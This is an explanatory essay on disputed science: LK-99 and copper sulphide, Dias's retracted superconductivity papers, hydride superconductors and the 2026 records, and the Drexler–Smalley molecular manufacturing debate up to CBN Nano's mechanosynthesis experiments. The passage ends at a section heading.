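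One of the preprints, *Superconductor Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O showing levitation at room temperature...* (2023), gave a method for making the material. The experimenter heats lead oxide with lead sulphate, separately heats copper with phosphorus, grinds the two products together, seals them in an evacuated quartz tube and bakes them at 925°C. A materials laboratory has everything needed to do this, and at least one well-equipped amateur also tried it. Ross Colman, who took part in a live online attempt at Charles University in Prague, complained that the recipe left a lot to guesswork. For instance, it did not mention that the material melts at 925°C.

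The first attempts to replicate LK-99 failed. V. P. S. Awana's group at India's National Physical Laboratory made a sample that became weakly magnetised near a strong magnet instead of being repelled by it, and a group at Beihang University in Beijing made a semiconductor. Two teams of theorists calculated that the ideal compound would have "flat bands", an arrangement of electron energies that sometimes accompanies superconductivity, and LK-99's fans on social media were elated. But one of those theorists, Sinéad Griffin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had also calculated that the flat bands vanish if the copper goes into the site it enters more easily.

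Supporters could blame each failed replication on a badly made sample, as cold fusion's defenders had blamed bad palladium. This was plausible, because a team led from Princeton found at least three different components in the best crystal from its own batch. Two laboratories could therefore follow the recipe faithfully and end up with different mixtures.

A by-product of the recipe, copper sulphide (Cu₂S), turned out to explain the drop in resistivity. It forms when the copper and sulphur compounds are baked together, and Lee's Korean team had acknowledged that its sample contained this impurity. In August, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) reported in *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9&lt;x&lt;1.1) containing Cu2S* that the resistivity of a pellet pressed from commercial copper sulphide powder fell from 13.7 ohm-centimetres at 385.6 K to 0.006 at 381.5 K as it cooled, a factor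 of about 2,300. Lee's team had reported its own drop at about 378 K. On an ordinary graph, the pellet's resistivity appears to fall to zero, but 0.006 ohm-centimetres is still a few thousand times the resistivity of copper metal.

The Beijing researchers also made two batches of LK-99, one with roughly 5% copper sulphide and one with roughly 70%. In both, the resistivity changed abruptly near 370 K without reaching zero. Copper sulphide's crystal structure changes at this transition, which occurs at a different temperature on warming than on cooling. The difference was 13 K in their pure copper sulphide pellet. An ordinary superconducting transition shows no such difference, so they suggested that Lee's group measure its samples during both warming and cooling to tell the two apart.

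By 15 August, when Harris reviewed the attempts for Physics World, Michael Fuhrer, a physicist at Monash University, had called the Beijing result "the final nail in the coffin".

At the University of Houston, Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues then followed the Korean recipe and reproduced the resistance drop, the magnetic shift near 400 K and the voltage jumps (*Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99*, 2023). Lee's group had taken the jumps as a sign that a large current was destroying the superconductivity. The Houston group attached a thermometer and found that the current was heating the sample until its copper sulphide changed structure. They also made LK-99 by a different route, adding the copper only after the lead apatite had formed. This sample contained no copper sulphide and showed none of the anomalies. It was an excellent insulator, with a resistivity above 10¹¹ ohm-centimetres.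 The Indian laboratory also found no superconductivity in a purer sample of its own, as reported in *Absence of superconductivity in LK-99 at ambient conditions* (2023).

Two other pieces of evidence failed for different reasons. Lee's group had published diamagnetism stronger than a perfect superconductor's, which is impossible because a material cannot expel more than all of the field. The half-floating fragment was the one effect the Houston group did not reproduce, but researchers at Peking University got flakes of their own material to half float and found that they were weakly ferromagnetic.

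The Houston experiment was much harder to dismiss than an ordinary failed replication, in which the experimenter sees nothing and may have made the wrong material. The Houston group saw the same signals as Lee's group, but not in the sample that had no copper sulphide. Anyone who still believed the claim would have to say that the original sample contained both a real superconductor and copper sulphide, which imitates one at about the right temperature. That is still possible. Colman thought a single unusual grain might be responsible, in which case nobody could hope to reproduce it. Fuhrer answered that science "isn't a court of law", and that once a simple explanation was available there was no reason to keep considering the extraordinary one.

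The verdict that LK-99 is not a superconductor has held for more than three years. Hou's group measured zero resistance in its LK-99 well below room temperature but saw no Meissner effect. The group itself ruled out superconductivity and attributed the reading to a channel of copper and lead running through the sample. Yuan and colleagues suspect instead that the reading came from a voltage contact that was cut off.

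### The copper oxides of 1986

Easy replication can also confirm a surprising claim quickly. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, reported that the resistance of an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper began to fall steeply at around 35 K. The record temperature for superconductivity, 23.2 K, had stood since the early 1970s. Few people expected a ceramic to beat it, and Bednorz and Müller put the word "possible" in their title.

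Bednorz and Müller's paper appeared in September 1986. By the end of the year, groups in Tokyo and Houston had reproduced the result, and the Tokyo group had also detected the magnetic signature of superconductivity. Early in 1987, Ching-Wu Chu in Houston, Maw-Kuen Wu in Alabama and their colleagues found a related oxide that superconducts at 93 K. Liquid nitrogen boils at 77 K, so anyone with a flask of it, a magnet and a pellet of the oxide could now watch the pellet float. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize that autumn. Chu was still testing such claims in 2023, when he coauthored Houston's study of LK-99.

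Like LK-99, the first copper oxide samples were impure mixed powders made in a furnace. But in 1986 purer copper oxide samples gave a sharper transition, whereas purifying LK-99 destroyed the effect. Physicists accepted that the copper oxides superconduct without knowing why, and they still do not agree on the reason. The theory for LK-99 looked promising for a few days, but experiments contradicted it.

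### Ranga Dias's claims

In October 2020 Ranga Dias, a physicist at the University of Rochester in New York, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen superconducted at 288 K under a pressure of 267 gigapascals (GPa), or about 2.6 million atmospheres. Researchers reach such pressures by squeezing a sample, typically 10 to 20 micrometres wide, between the tips of two diamonds. A sample 15 micrometres wide has about 1/300,000 of the volume of a similarly shaped grain one millimetre wide.

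Few laboratories can do this, and even they often fail. Dumé (2025) reports in *Ternary hydride shows signs of room-temperature superconductivity at high pressures* that one experienced Chinese group damaged at least 70 pairs of diamonds while making a single new compound. When failure is this common, a failed replication is very weak evidence against a claim, so the dispute moved to the data.

The magnetic evidence was the weak point. The apparatus around a tiny sample responds to a magnetic field far more strongly than the sample does, so experimenters record a background and subtract it. The result is a small difference between large numbers, as cold fusion's excess heat was, and a badly chosen background can put a step in the curve that the sample did not produce. Jorge Hirsch, a theorist at the University of California, San Diego, asked for the raw measurements and waited about a year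 for them. *Nature* retracted the paper in September 2022, saying the group had subtracted the background by a non-standard procedure that the paper did not describe. The authors stood by their result.

In March 2023 Dias announced another room-temperature superconductor at the American Physical Society's meeting in Las Vegas. The material, lutetium hydride with some nitrogen in it, supposedly worked at 294 K and only 1 GPa, a pressure that far more laboratories can reach. A day after the paper came out, a Chinese-led team posted results on a related compound that superconducted only at about 70 K and 218 GPa, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese-led research team raises doubts about US room-temperature superconductor*. This was not a replication, because the compound and the pressure were different.

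*Nature* retracted the paper on 7 November 2023, eight months after publishing it. Conover and Riordon report in Science News that eight of the 11 authors, not including Dias, had asked for the retraction, partly because the paper "does not accurately reflect the provenance of the investigated materials". According to an editor's note to Quanta Magazine's *Room Temperature Superconductor Discovery Meets With Resistance* (2023), the published plot of resistivity also did not match the paper's description of it.

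Dias's graduate students, who had the best access to the evidence, had repeatedly raised concerns, according to Inside Higher Ed. Its account of *Nature*'s inquiry also describes serious flaws in how the university and the journals handled the matter. A confidential 124-page university report, which came to light in a lawsuit, set out the extent of his misconduct (Garisto, 2024, *Official investigation reveals how superconductivity physicist faked blockbuster results*). The investigators concluded that he had fabricated data. By November 2024 Rochester no longer employed him.

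If a researcher has invented data, there may be no impurity, such as copper sulphide, for another laboratory to find. Someone has to compare the published curves with the original files, which outsiders in this case could not get without the authors' cooperation or an official inquiry. LK-99's critics could reproduce the misleading signal from the recipe alone.

### Hydrides under pressure

Dias's retractions did not discredit the field he worked in. In December 2014 Drozdov, Eremets and a colleague reported that hydrogen sulphide superconducted at 190 K under extreme pressure. The next year, in *Nature*, they reported 203 K at about 150 GPa. The superconducting compound turned out to be H₃S, which forms when hydrogen sulphide is compressed.

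The group offered four kinds of evidence: the resistance fell sharply to zero, a magnetic field lowered the transition temperature, the magnetic susceptibility changed, and the transition shifted when they replaced hydrogen with deuterium. In conventional superconductors, vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs, and heavier atoms vibrate more slowly. In the simplest version of the theory, the transition temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of the atomic mass. Deuterium has twice the mass of hydrogen, so it should lower the transition temperature from 203 K to about 144 K. The group found a pronounced shift, which was good evidence because an accidental loss of electrical contact should not depend on the mass of the hydrogen.

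More hydrides followed, and other groups have reproduced several of them. A review, *Superconductor discovery in the emerging paradigm of Materials Informatics* (2025), lists a yttrium hydride that superconducts at 243 K among the replicated results. Most specialists accept that the hydrides superconduct, but Hirsch restated his objections in *Hydride superconductivity* (2025), and Yuan and colleagues added theirs in November 2026.

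Their case begins with the samples, which nearly always contain several compounds, some of them insulating. Above the transition, the resistance of H₃S samples ranges from 0.03 to 300 ohms, far too wide a range to be explained by differences in sample size. Below the transition, some hydride samples give negative resistances, as some of the group's niobium mixtures did. Zhou and colleagues watched lanthanum hydride lose hydrogen over several weeks. Samples with between three and about ten hydrogen atoms per lanthanum atom reached zero resistance at nearly the same temperature, around 80 K, although nobody has reported superconductivity in the compound with three. A surviving path of superconducting material through the sample might explain this, but Yuan and colleagues reply that partly superconducting mixtures rarely show such sharp transitions.

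These are reasons to distrust a resistance curve on its own, but they apply much less to magnetic measurements, which do not rely on the electrical contacts. *Generalized Critical-State Analysis of Local Field Screening in High-Pressure Yttrium Polyhydride* (2026) lists several such measurements. One group found that sulphur and lanthanum hydrides screen out magnetic fields, and later that they trap magnetic flux. Others imaged the screening in hydrides of cerium and lanthanum, using atomic-scale defects in diamond as field sensors. Hirsch and his colleague Frank Marsiglio dispute the interpretation of one of the H₃S experiments. The same paper describes their argument as consistent but dependent on assumptions about the shape and graininess of the sample.

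The sceptics have shown that a mixture of metal and insulator can give a reading of zero resistance without being a superconductor. They argue that the hydride results resemble those from such mixtures, but in their earlier paper, *Zero resistance when metals mixed with insulators* (2025), they accept that hydride superconductivity may be real. Zhu's group went further with LK-99 by identifying the impurity and measuring it by itself. An equivalent test for the hydrides would be to measure the resistance of each stretch between contacts inside the diamond cell, below the transition temperature, to see whether a voltage contact has lost its connection to the sample.

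### The records in late 2026

The record temperature for superconductivity at ordinary pressure stood at 133 K from 1993 until 2026, when Chu's group raised it to 151 K (−122°C). In *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026) squeezed the previous record-holder, a copper oxide containing mercury, cooled it to 4.2 K and suddenly released the pressure. The material kept part of the improvement gained under pressure, and four samples became superconducting at between 147 and 151 K. Magnetic measurements on one of them showed that most of its volume was superconducting, though at about 140 K, perhaps because it had warmed up while being removed from the pressure cell. A fifth sample showed a drop at 172 K, which the group reported as unresolved because it could not reproduce it.

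Claims of superconductivity under pressure now reach room temperature. In *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K...*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) report that they squeezed lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen to about 260 GPa and saw the resistance begin to drop at up to 298 K. The resistance reached zero in two cells. A magnetic field of 9 tesla lowered one transition temperature by 11 K, and X-rays showed a crystal structure that the group had predicted. They also checked that all four electrical contacts still conducted, which answers Hirsch's objection if the contacts also conducted below the transition. But they have not measured the Meissner effect, because the samples are so small. Sven Friedemann of the University of Bristol, who was not involved, told Dumé that the results strongly suggested superconductivity.

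*Ternary superhydrides under pressure of Anderson's theorem*, a separate study of the same three elements, found a drop near 274 K that may be superconducting, in what appears to be a different compound. This is some support but not a replication. *Physicists Just Set a New World Record For Superconductors* (Irving, July 2026) still listed a lanthanum hydride, at 260 K, as the warmest superconductor.

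Nobody has confirmed a superconductor that works at both room temperature and ordinary pressure. LK-99 was one of several candidates. In work going back to 1990, Djurek has reported signs of superconductivity at up to 356 K in a mixture of silver, lead and copper oxides. Thapa and colleagues have made a similar claim since 2018 for silver particles in gold. Zen has done so since 2020 for thin niobium sheets full of holes, with zero resistance in 7 of 18 samples.

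None of these claims needs a diamond cell to test, and other groups have reproduced the zero resistance in gold and silver. Easy replication hasn't settled them, because repeating a four-contact measurement can repeat its error. Nobody has yet found the cause of the signal in these materials and then made a sample without that cause, as the Beijing and Houston groups did for LK-99. Yuan and colleagues now propose that cut-off voltage contacts explain all three claims. Anyone with a sample can test that by measuring each stretch between contacts separately.

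## What did Drexler and Smalley disagree about, and why could argument not decide it?

K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build products molecule by molecule. This was a claim about a design, so critics had no sample to test, as they did with LK-99. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, replied that no such machine could ever exist. They argued in print from 2001 to 2003, and neither refuted the other. Whether the machines were possible depended on which chemical reactions would work reliably when a machine brought the molecules together, and hardly anyone had tried to carry out reactions that way.

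### From proteins to factories

Drexler first published the idea in *Molecular Engineering* (1981), a short paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Living cells contain many molecular machines made of protein. Drexler reasoned that once chemists could design new proteins, they could build machinery that positions reactive groups of atoms precisely, and use it to make other devices to atomic specifications.

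Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) was much bolder. It described "assemblers", something like industrial robots of molecular size, which could also build copies of themselves. The copying matters because one assembler would be too slow to be useful. At a billion atoms per second, it would need about 1.6 million years to assemble a gram of carbon. Making a useful amount would take an astronomical number of assemblers, and the obvious way to get them is to have assemblers build more. Drexler also warned that replicating machines could threaten life on Earth.

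In *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Drexler described factories instead. Conveyors would carry molecules to devices that press them against a growing workpiece. This process, called mechanosynthesis, forms chemical bonds by mechanically positioning reactive molecules at chosen sites. Larger devices would then join the resulting blocks into bigger and bigger parts.

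Drexler gave some of the arithmetic in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015). A conveyor moving at 10 centimetres per second, with molecules one nanometre (a billionth of a metre) apart, delivers 100 million molecules per second. Even at a hundredth of that rate, which he used to be cautious, a factory about a metre across could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds.

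### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley later wrote that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had sparked his interest in nanotechnology. By 2000 he was a leading spokesman for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme. That April, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published a much-discussed essay on the dangers of such technologies. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler cofounded, holds that Smalley attacked molecular manufacturing because he feared for the programme's funding. That may be true, but his motive doesn't affect whether his objections were right.

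Smalley set out two of his objections to Drexler's assemblers in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001. The electrons that bond atoms together respond to every atom nearby, so a machine that inserts one atom must also control its neighbours. Smalley supposed that this would take a separate manipulator for each atom, all working in a space about a nanometre across. He argued that the manipulators would not fit because they are made of atoms too, and called this the fat fingers problem. The second objection, the sticky fingers problem, was that a manipulator would bond to the atom it carried and could not let go.

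Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to one another and don't need to be held. His allies Freitas and Merkle answered in more detail in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). They pointed out that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other. Wilson Ho and a colleague had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument whose sharp tip can image and move atoms.

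A designer can address stickiness by choosing reactions in which the workpiece binds the molecule more strongly than the tip does. Drexler had worked out one such reaction on paper. The tip inserts a reactive carbon group into the workpiece, twists 90 degrees to break half of the double bond still holding the group to the tip, and pulls away to break the rest.

Smalley also concluded more than his argument supported. In the passages that Finney (2001) copied to a mailing list, Smalley wrote that it would "often" be impossible to release an atom in the right spot, then concluded that self-replicating nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". If release often fails, the designer has fewer reactions to choose from but may still have enough.

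### Water, enzymes and a short list

On 1 December 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News* printed four letters, two from each man, under the title *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). In the opening letter, Drexler wrote that assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", did not need fingers. Enzymes are proteins that speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes are molecular machines that build proteins. He meant that cells do precise chemistry without holding every atom.

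Smalley took Drexler to mean that assemblers would use enzymes. He asked where the enzymes would come from and how the machine would detect damaged ones. He said that enzymes work only in water, so such a machine could not make anything unstable in water. Living things cannot make a crystal of silicon, or steel, or most of the other materials modern technology depends on. Smalley asked Drexler to describe any similarly precise chemistry he had that worked without water.

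Smalley was wrong that enzymes need water. A commenter on the physicist Richard Jones's blog later pointed to two decades of research on enzymes that work without it. But this research did little to support Drexler's position, because enzymes don't make steel in dry solvents either.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. In ordinary chemistry, a solvent lets molecules drift into contact and surrounds them with an environment that helps them react. In his factories, conveyors would bring the molecules together, and chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site would provide that environment. Most side reactions would not occur, because molecules that might react wrongly would never meet. He then turned to engineering, saying that computers, spare parts and safety margins would take care of errors and breakdowns. Smalley, who had asked about chemistry, complained that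 Drexler was back in his "mechanical world".

Smalley's last letter contains his best objection. A reaction among ten atoms involves about thirty coordinates, three for each atom, and a robot arm controls only a few of them. Smalley granted that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. Drexler had said that an engineer could then choose other conditions or another product. Smalley answered that the list of choices that worked reliably would be "a very, very short list". This is a claim about how many reactions work, so showing that assemblers don't need fingers could not refute it. The exchange ended with that letter, so Drexler did not reply to the objection in the magazine.

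Jones doubted that molecular manufacturing was a promising approach, but he did not accept the argument about coordinates. In Soft Machines' *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, he pointed out that chemists get good yields even though nobody steers the atoms in a flask. The energy of a group of atoms can be pictured as a landscape, with the starting molecules and the product in two valleys joined by a pass. The atoms go over the pass because every other route is much higher. Fixing one molecule in place only removes some of the wrong routes. Jones concluded that if Smalley's argument were correct, ordinary chemistry would be impossible too.

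Jones also cited an experiment in which Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used a scanning tunnelling microscope to prepare two molecules of iodobenzene, drag them together and join them to make biphenyl. However, they worked at 20 kelvin, presumably to keep the molecules still, and they needed electrons from the tip to drive the reaction. The experiment showed that a chosen pair of molecules can react at a chosen place, but not that mechanical positioning alone would be enough, or that it would work at room temperature.

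Drexler and Smalley were often discussing different machines. Smalley attacked the self-replicating robot that Drexler had described in 1986, and promised children that there would be "no such monster". Drexler defended the factory he had described in 1992, which contained no roaming robots. He was partly to blame for the confusion, because he had used "universal assembler" as a heading in *Engines of Creation*, although he also wrote there that assemblers could not build everything that could exist.

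### What each side would have had to show

To prove his case, Smalley needed a reason that applied to every possible reaction, tip and surface, and neither of his finger problems came close to being that general. Drexler needed a set of reactions that could add atoms, remove them and reload the tip, each with a measured error rate, and that together could build something useful. Freitas and Merkle wrote that exhibiting a single feasible design would demonstrate feasibility, which is true, but a design on paper is feasible only if its reactions work.

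Calculation could deal with some objections. Early critics had argued that heat would shake molecular machines too much for precise work. A tip held by a support of stiffness *k*ₛ jitters by about

σ = √(*k*_B*T* ÷ *k*ₛ)

where *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, σ is 0.02 nanometres. That is well under the 0.1 nanometres or so of precision that Drexler's scheme needs.

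Error rates are much harder to calculate. If an unwanted reaction has an energy barrier higher than the intended one by Δ*E*, it occurs very roughly exp(−Δ*E* ÷ *k*_B*T*) times as often. A margin of 0.7 electronvolts at room temperature gives about two errors in a trillion operations. But if the calculated margin is 0.1 electronvolts too high, a typical inaccuracy for this kind of calculation, the true error rate is nearly fifty times higher. The calculation also covers only the unwanted reactions someone thought to include. Errors also add up over many steps. If a part takes a million steps to build and the error rate is one in a million, only 37% of parts have no flaw.

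The best evidence for Drexler's side was the ribosome, a machine that follows instructions and joins molecules in the right order without fingers. But it works in water, uses a standard set of amino acids, and makes a chain. Drexler proposed to work without water and make materials like diamond, which have strong bonds in three dimensions. The ribosome therefore disproves the claim that no machine can do positional chemistry, but it provides little evidence about how many other reactions a machine could carry out.

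### Moriarty's objections

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, knew the relevant experiments better than either man because he moved atoms with scanning probe microscopes. Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, called computer-controlled chemistry with single atoms or molecules a "demonstrably valid concept" and thought Smalley had misunderstood important parts of Drexler's proposal. But he found that *Nanosystems* lacked the "low-level machine language", meaning the detailed chemistry of each step for a particular material.

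He pressed the point at a public debate in Nottingham in 2005. Nobody had yet mechanically pulled a single hydrogen atom off a diamond surface, which was the most basic step in Drexler's scheme. He asked how proponents could claim that there were no showstoppers when "not one experiment has been done".

Moriarty thought Drexler had chosen his material well, since most of the analysis in *Nanosystems* concerns diamond surfaces covered with hydrogen. He did not see why others extended the scheme to nearly every element, and he called the idea that assemblers could make virtually anything "fundamentally flawed". It is unclear how far he disagreed with Drexler himself, who said in 2015 his factories would work mainly with light elements such as carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and silicon.

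Moriarty then got funding to try the experiments, which neither side had done. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he made little progress with diamond but more with silicon. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014*, he explained that large, flat areas with few defects are easier to prepare on silicon. Another difficulty he described was that experimenters have to know which atoms are at the end of the microscope tip and restore them when they change. Other groups had swapped single tin and silicon atoms between a tip and a surface, but nobody had built a three-dimensional object while controlling every atom's path. Moriarty optimistically guessed that this might be possible in about 30 years, for very small objects and with no way to scale it up.

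Jones questioned a different step in Drexler's plan. Drexler expected the first machines to be made of biological molecules and to work in water. These machines would be too floppy to place small molecules more precisely than to about a nanometre. They would have to build stiffer machines, which would build still stiffer ones, until the machines could work without water. Jones could not see how anyone would get from the soft machines to the stiff ones, though he could not rule it out either.

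### The 2006 review

Asking neutral experts was an old idea. Nelson and Shipbaugh (1995) suggested a careful and objective assessment of feasibility in *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Drexler asked for an independent review in both of his 2003 letters.

Congress nearly ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The May 2003 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) called for the study to identify the main barriers and seek a consensus on feasibility. If the technology was feasible, the study would also estimate when it could be achieved and recommend a research agenda. *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (Rawstern, 2003) collects statements on what happened next. The NanoBusiness Alliance,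 a trade group, told Senator John McCain's staff that the provision was troublesome and that the government should concentrate on technologies with a market in the next 15 years or so. Its director, Mark Modzelewski, dismissed the subject as "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

In the final law, now part of the U.S. Code, Congress asked instead whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible, meaning molecules arranging themselves without a machine to position them. Philip Ball remarked that its feasibility was already beyond question.

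The National Research Council committee that reviewed the national programme seems to have agreed with Ball. In the chapter *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), the committee quickly found self-assembly feasible for materials and simple devices. It then chose to consider the broader question of whether manufacturing systems could build complex things with molecular precision.

The committee knew of relevant experiments. Since the 1990s, a group at the University of Illinois had been removing chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon, though with an electric current instead of the mechanical pull Moriarty had asked about. Researchers in Australia had used the method to place single phosphorus atoms in a silicon crystal. But scaling up to a factory was "still a daunting task". The committee granted that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but found his proposals hard to evaluate because nobody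 had demonstrated many of the key concepts.

The committee found that the range of reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies such systems could eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". This leaves open whether the technology is feasible. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory. It also suggested small proof-of-principle studies that would be valuable in their own right.

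Drexler's supporters were pleased. In *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the Foresight Institute called the result "quite good compared to previous reports" and asked for federal funding to follow. Drexler later described the recommendations as favourable. Sceptics could point to the committee's refusal to treat his calculations as predictions, and its remark that most nanoscale scientists thought it too early to predict what such systems could do. The committee's failure to identify a specific error in those calculations is only weak support for them, because it spent only about four pages on the subject.

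### How the dispute lapsed

Few of the experiments were carried out. Battelle, a research organisation, and the Foresight Institute published a roadmap in 2007, but Jones found that it gave little detail on how to do what it listed. In the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, he recalled that some progress with design software had stopped around 2008.

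For *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy interviewed five people who knew the subject, including Drexler, Jones and Moriarty. The report found no scientific consensus on whether the technology was feasible in principle, no generally accepted proof or refutation, and no focused effort to develop it. The Foresight Institute had taken in $814,135 in 2013 and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing $2,194, whereas the national nanotechnology programme had a budget of more than $1.5 billion for 2015. Moriarty said that the debate had not changed significantly in ten years.

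In McMullin's terms, the dispute ended mainly by abandonment and partly by closure, when Congress dropped the study. We can infer little from this about whether molecular manufacturing is possible, because so few people tried it. Freitas and Merkle had suggested in 2004 that the first assembler or nanofactory might arrive between 2015 and 2019, and that the date depended more on funding than on technical difficulty. No assembler was built, but the funding did not come either.

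The fight over the word "nanotechnology" is part of the reason. Drexler introduced the word in the mid-1980s for his own proposal, but by the early 2000s agencies were using it for almost any research on very small structures. Moriarty noted that patterns of atoms surface scientists once called "surface reconstructions" had become nanowires and nanodots, names more likely to attract funding. The New Atlantis (2004) reported that politicians still had Drexler's vision in mind when they voted for the funding. Researchers in the new field therefore benefited from his promises but were also exposed to the fears he had raised, and it suited them to call assemblers impossible. Drexler complained in 2003 that laboratories working towards molecular manufacturing had to hide their intentions. He wrote in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* (AI Prospects) that the word had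 been "hijacked".

Kaplan and Radin (2011) argue in *Bounding an emerging technology* that magazine editors made things worse by turning a complicated set of uncertainties into two opposed views, and that the Drexler–Smalley letters were part of this. Readers learned that one famous man thought the technology was possible and another thought it never would be, but this didn't help anyone decide which reaction to try first.

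Drexler told Open Philanthropy that progress had stalled because people did not agree on whether the technology was feasible or how to develop it. Jones thought it had stalled mainly because the science is hard, although he acknowledged that ambitious, uncertain projects struggle to get grants. Moriarty's experience supports Jones's view, since he had the money and still found working with diamond very slow. But that is only one project, and Jones also thought that about £10 million a year for ten years would probably bring progress. Scientists needed experiments to agree on whether the technology was feasible, but funders were reluctant to pay for them until there was some agreement.

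Some official interest remained. In August 2015 the US Department of Energy held a workshop where Drexler (2015), in *Molecular Additive Manufacturing*, presented a plan that began with larger molecular building blocks. New mechanosynthesis experiments followed in 2025 and 2026.

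## What did the mechanosynthesis experiments of 2025 and 2026 settle?

The new experiments came from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Its principal scientist, Damian Allis, writes on Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* page that it began as the Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017. The Canadian government also contributed money, so Drexler's allies had the funding they had lacked. Freitas and Merkle are among the main papers' authors.

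By June 2026 the company's researchers had used mechanical positioning to remove single hydrogen and silicon atoms from chosen places. They had also placed pairs of carbon atoms in chosen places and joined one pair to another. These results contradict Smalley's claim that such chemistry could not work, but most questions about a molecular factory remain open.

### Earlier steps

*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) traces the work back to 1990, when Eigler and Schweizer positioned xenon atoms on nickel with a scanning tunnelling microscope. Xenon barely sticks to a surface, so this showed little about making strong chemical bonds. The Illinois group broke strong bonds when it removed hydrogen from silicon, but it used electrons from the tip to do so.

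Other researchers then manipulated atoms mechanically, without using electrons. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2003 experiment in which Oyabu's group moved selected atoms vertically by gently pressing a microscope tip into a surface. In 2017 Taleana Huff, who later joined the CBN team, and her colleagues mechanically bonded single hydrogen atoms to silicon.

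It was already clear that mechanical force could make and break individual bonds, but experimenters lacked a tool that behaved the same way every time. They often prepare a metal tip by pushing it into the surface, which leaves an unknown arrangement of atoms at the end of the tip, and the reaction depends on that arrangement.

### Swapping the tip and the surface

An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp tip just above a flat surface and applies a voltage. Electrons cross the gap, producing a current that changes steeply with distance, so scanning the tip produces a map of the surface. If a broad, flat probe scans a sharp spike instead, the map shows the probe's surface.

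CBN uses this reversal. Its probe is a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall. Heating it at 1,200°C for five minutes leaves a clean, flat terrace at the top, tens of nanometres across, which serves as the building site. Widely spaced molecules stand on the opposite surface, and each produces its own picture of the terrace as the probe passes. The experimenter changes tools by moving the probe to another molecule, and can also use a fresh molecule to inspect what the previous one did.

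Heating the probe solved much of the tip problem. The team had earlier tried to make crystalline silicon probes inside the microscope, which took from a few hours to a month. A probe can be heated at least a dozen times and come out clean each time.

The main tool molecule is a small cage of carbon atoms with a germanium atom at the top. Three legs bond it to the surface, and a pair of carbon atoms sticks up from the germanium. An iodine atom caps the pair and stops it from reacting too early. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the company had described a simpler molecule that could deliver a single carbon atom with two hydrogens.

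### One carbon transfer

Cowie and colleagues work in a very high vacuum at 4 kelvin, with a layer of hydrogen making the silicon terrace unreactive. A transfer goes as follows:

1. Voltage pulses remove two hydrogen atoms from opposite sides of a trough between rows of silicon atoms. This leaves two reactive sites.
2. Away from those sites, a higher voltage removes the tool's iodine cap. The picture suddenly shifts in height and loses detail, which tells the experimenter that the cap has gone.
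3. The experimenter centres the carbon pair under the two sites, sets the voltage to zero and switches off the microscope's automatic height control.
4. The probe and tool approach by a set distance and separate, and the experimenter takes another picture. If nothing has changed, the next approach is 50 picometres deeper. (A picometre is a trillionth of a metre, and the carbon pair is about 120 picometres long.)
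5. At some depth, the outer carbon atom bonds to silicon. As the surfaces separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks. The free end of the pair then tips over and bonds to the other site.
6. The experimenter moves to an unused molecule and takes a picture of the result.

Electricity prepares the sites and the tool, but no current flows during the transfer itself, unlike in Hla's experiment.

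Step 5 also shows why calculation alone struggled to settle the dispute. For the carbon to stay on the silicon, the germanium–carbon bond must break before the silicon–carbon bond does. Calculations on small model molecules put the strength of the germanium–carbon bond at 5.200 electronvolts and that of the silicon–carbon bond at 5.139, which suggests, by a very narrow margin, that the silicon–carbon bond would break first. In the experiments, the germanium–carbon bond usually broke instead. A simulation of the whole motion predicted the transfer, but anyone comparing only the bond strengths could easily have concluded that the tool would keep its carbon.

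### How they identified the products

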